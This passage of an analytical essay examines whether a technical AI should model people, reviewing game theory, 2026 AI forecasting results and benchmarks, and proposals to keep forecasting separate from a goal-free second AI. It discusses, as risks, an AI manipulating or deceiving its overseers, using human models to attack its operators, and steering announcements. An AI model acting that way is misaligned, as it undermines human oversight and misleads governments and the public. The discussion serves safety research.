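Hindsight makes these predictions look better, because anyone filling in such a table knows what happened. Still, the model is useful when rivals fear each other and understand what is at stake. The American government could have used it in 1945 to foresee that a show of strength might speed up Soviet work on a bomb.

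The main weakness of game theory here is that someone has to supply the players' goals. Suppose a government thinks a national AI programme has an even chance of success and would cost 30. If the government values success at 50, the expected return is 25 and it does nothing. If it values success at 80, the expected return is 40 and it goes ahead. AlphaGo may have influenced China mainly by leading its leaders to value success more. The formula can represent that change, but neither game theory nor computer science can show that a Go match would cause it.

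Treating a state as one player also leaves out its internal disputes and the motives they create. For example, China's science ministry seems to have wanted a national AI plan partly to regain influence over other ministries.

A rational-player model is, strictly speaking, a human model, since a list of what governments value is information about people. But a short list hand-written by engineers would hardly help an AI deceive them, so it carries little of the risk that worried Kumar and Garrabrant. A general understanding of agents is more dangerous. In the 2021 discussion, one participant pointed out that an AI might attack whoever was running it without knowing they were human. Garrabrant found reasoning about agents in general worrying, though less so than reasoning about humans. Shah thought that anyone trying to exclude dangerous reasoning should probably exclude general reasoning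 about agents too.

Kumar and Garrabrant also advised developers to decide early whether to use human models, and then to do it very well or not at all. The rational-player approach goes against this advice, because it gives up some of the protection that comes from ignorance and still would not have predicted the reaction to AlphaGo. It makes most sense as a separate calculation that people run with numbers they have chosen, so that the AI doesn't need to understand agents.

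### How well AI forecasts world events

Language models learn a lot about people from their training data, so their forecasts show what an AI that models people can do. By 2026 the best of them roughly matched expert human forecasters on short-term questions.

The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won by an average of only 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from luck. They had won by 1.25 points in the spring of 2026 and by 20 points a year before that. Individual professionals still took six of the top ten places in the summer, including the top four. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by about 12 points, so most bots were much worse than the best ones.

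Bots have done well in open competition too. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in August a bot was in first place in the Metaculus Cup and bots held five of the top ten positions. AI systems went on to take the top two places in September, the first time one had won. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions, and has since changed that view. Not every bot is this good; according to *AI forecasting in 2026*, one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd out of more than a thousand entrants in the spring Cup.

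A second test, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on prediction-market questions, which often require judgement about unusual events. But the institute last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison relies on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time.

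An AI's apparent good judgement could also come simply from copying market prices. *The copier line*, a critique of ForecastBench, compares the benchmark's forecasters with the market prices that accompanied the questions. Of 527 forecasters, 442 did worse than the price and none demonstrably beat it. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* also objects that an AI which follows the markets will share their overreactions to news. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer. It also cites Metaculus as evidence that professionals lead by a large margin, which was no longer true in 2026.

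The objection about copying matters a great deal for demonstrations, because a laboratory deciding whether to reveal a secret discovery has no market price to consult when traders don't know the discovery exists. The Metaculus questions are also much easier to define than a political reaction. Wilson's *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (2026) covers the spring season, in which forecasters estimated how many cars Tesla would deliver in a quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. An AI could answer both well and still be unable to predict how Beijing would respond to a new model.

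### Tests of reactions

Predicting what will happen is different from predicting what a particular action will change. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CivWorldBench*, tested both skills using Freeciv, a strategy game in which simulated civilisations trade, form alliances and fight. They saved a game, then ran it with and without one change, such as to a civilisation's treasury or its attitude to a neighbour. They asked eleven language models to predict the difference.

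Most models predicted the direction of the effect better than chance, but nearly all were bad at predicting its size. On a scale where a perfect forecast scores 1 and a forecast of no effect scores 0, nine of the eleven scored below −0.3 in the main setting, worse than if they had predicted no change. The models also revised their forecasts about as much for dummy alterations, which had little or no effect, as for real ones.

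Skill at ordinary forecasting did not reliably help models judge the civilisations' dispositions. GLM-5.3 was the best of the models at forecasting quantities such as economic output, but did worse than chance at inferring which civilisations were aggressive or keen on trade. A demonstration intervenes in other people's affairs, so this weakness is more relevant than the good results on Metaculus. The evidence is indirect, though, because the game's program controlled the civilisations and no real people took part. Li and colleagues found that overall scores in the game correlated with real forecasting results, but they could compare only a handful of models.

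Other research has found the opposite error. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) cites a study in which language models revised their forecasts too little, and inconsistently, when given new evidence. If models overreact in some settings and underreact in others, users can't correct them by scaling every forecast up or down.

*GPS-Bench* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the reactions of real institutions. It tests whether language models can identify whom a policy would affect and whether it would help or harm them. Its main example is the American chip export controls of 2022. Chipmakers lobbied to adjust the limits, foundries and allied countries changed their supply plans, and China answered with controls of its own.

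On a standard measure where 1 is perfect, models without special training scored 0.39 at identifying the affected parties and 0.77 at telling whether a policy would help or harm them. A small model trained on past cases reached 0.62 on the first task. Records of an organisation's past actions were more useful than elaborate descriptions of its character. These figures probably understate what AI could do by late 2026, because Le and colleagues used older models, partly so that the outcomes would not be in their training data. But the main results only score predictions of who gains and who loses, which leaves out the hardest part, predicting that a government would retaliate or a company would lobby.

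*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) examines whether AI can anticipate how share prices react to company news, using American companies from July 2024 to July 2026. Share prices respond within minutes and investors mostly want the same thing, whereas a government may take months to respond and its officials may want several incompatible things.

There seems to be no published test of how well AI can predict the reactions of rivals and governments to a technical demonstration. The nearest precedent is OpenAI's use of human forecasters to study acceleration before it released GPT-4, but OpenAI published no numbers from that work. Historical cases would make a poor test for current AI because the outcomes, such as Stalin's response to Hiroshima, are already in the training data. According to *When AI Navigates the Fog of War*, telling a model to predict as if it had not seen an outcome does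 not reliably reproduce the predictions it would make without that data. A fair test would have to collect predictions shortly before many new announcements, including those that turn out to draw no reaction.

### Human forecasters or a second AI

The simplest remedy for a STEM AI's ignorance of people is to let people decide what to do with its discoveries. An AI that only solves technical problems doesn't need to foresee political reactions if someone else does so before its discoveries become public. The argument that it can't foresee them therefore counts most against plans in which the AI acts in the world or chooses which discoveries to reveal.

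A STEM AI could not tell people which of its results were likely to provoke a strong political reaction, so they would have to look through everything it produced. They would also have to keep the forecasting panel small to protect secrets, and a small panel may lack important knowledge. The Franck Report, for example, was written without knowledge of how much Soviet spies had learned. Decision-makers would also have to be willing to listen. OpenAI's forecasters predicted that a longer delay would reduce the risk of a race, but the company launched GPT-4 anyway.

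A separate AI that does model people could examine far more discoveries. It would be safer if it made predictions without pursuing goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes such a design, called Scientist AI. The paper distinguishes an agent's intelligence, its ability to act in the world, and its goals. Scientist AI would keep the intelligence, while its training and additional safeguards would prevent it from developing goals. It would also treat a person's statement as evidence without assuming it was true, which would be useful for predicting what governments will do, since they often conceal their reasons.

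Engineers could give this second AI a description of a discovery and a draft announcement, and it would estimate the probability of a ban, a rival programme or no reaction. But if it exchanged information freely with the STEM AI, the two would together amount to one AI with a human model. People would have to control what information passed between the two. For instance, they could tell the STEM AI to work on a different problem without telling it that the first one would have alarmed China.

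Making an AI predict without planning may also be difficult. Kumar and Garrabrant warn that predicting what a scheming person will do can involve searching through possible schemes, so a predictor may contain something like a planner, though they thought this added only a little risk. Le and colleagues' finding about past behaviour suggests a more modest alternative, a forecaster trained mainly on what ministries, companies and regulators have done. It would have less knowledge of individual psychology to use if it tried to manipulate its overseers, but it would probably miss a reaction without precedent, such as China's to a Go match.

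### Foreseeing and steering

Any system that can foresee reactions can also help someone steer them. If an AI can estimate how a government will react to one announcement, it can do the same for thousands of variations, and its user can pick the one most likely to produce the desired result. A laboratory could use it to find wording that avoids a panic, while a company that wanted the government to ban a competitor's product could use it to start a panic. Kumar and Garrabrant warned that an AI with accurate human models is not far from one that manipulates people.

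One reader thought the essay's warning was exaggerated. The reader argued that if a police analyst built a simple statistical model to predict which crimes detectives will solve, it would be absurd to object that the model was close to planning the perfect crime. This is a fair reply for simple models, which use a few fixed facts about each case. It is less reassuring for a system that accepts any plan or text as input, because a user can keep changing the input until the prediction is favourable.

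By Shah's way of counting information, choosing the best of four announcements takes 2 bits, while choosing the best of a million takes about 20. A laboratory could therefore limit the AI's influence by having people write a few honest drafts and using the AI only to compare them. This would probably be enough to catch a disastrous announcement, but would leave little room for engineering a precise reaction. Competition would make the limit on drafts hard to maintain, because a company that tested a million might gain an advantage over one that tested four.

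Steering is not always objectionable. Jervis recommends reassuring a fearful rival, which means choosing actions for their effect on the rival's beliefs. The Franck Report suggested offering to renounce the bomb for the same purpose. Such reassurance is legitimate if it is honest, but an AI's overseers may find honesty hard to verify, because they would see the AI calculating what Chinese officials fear whether it was helping to calm Beijing or to deceive it. Garrabrant's argument about oversight applies here too, and it applies strongly to an AI that writes announcements and releases them without human approval.

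The risk of manipulation is a weaker argument against using any AI to forecast reactions than against letting a STEM AI model people. Companies and governments already try to steer each other, and they can already consult language models that forecast about as well as experts. Keeping a STEM AI ignorant of people makes it harder for that AI to manipulate its overseers, but doesn't stop its owners or their rivals from using a different AI to manipulate everyone else.
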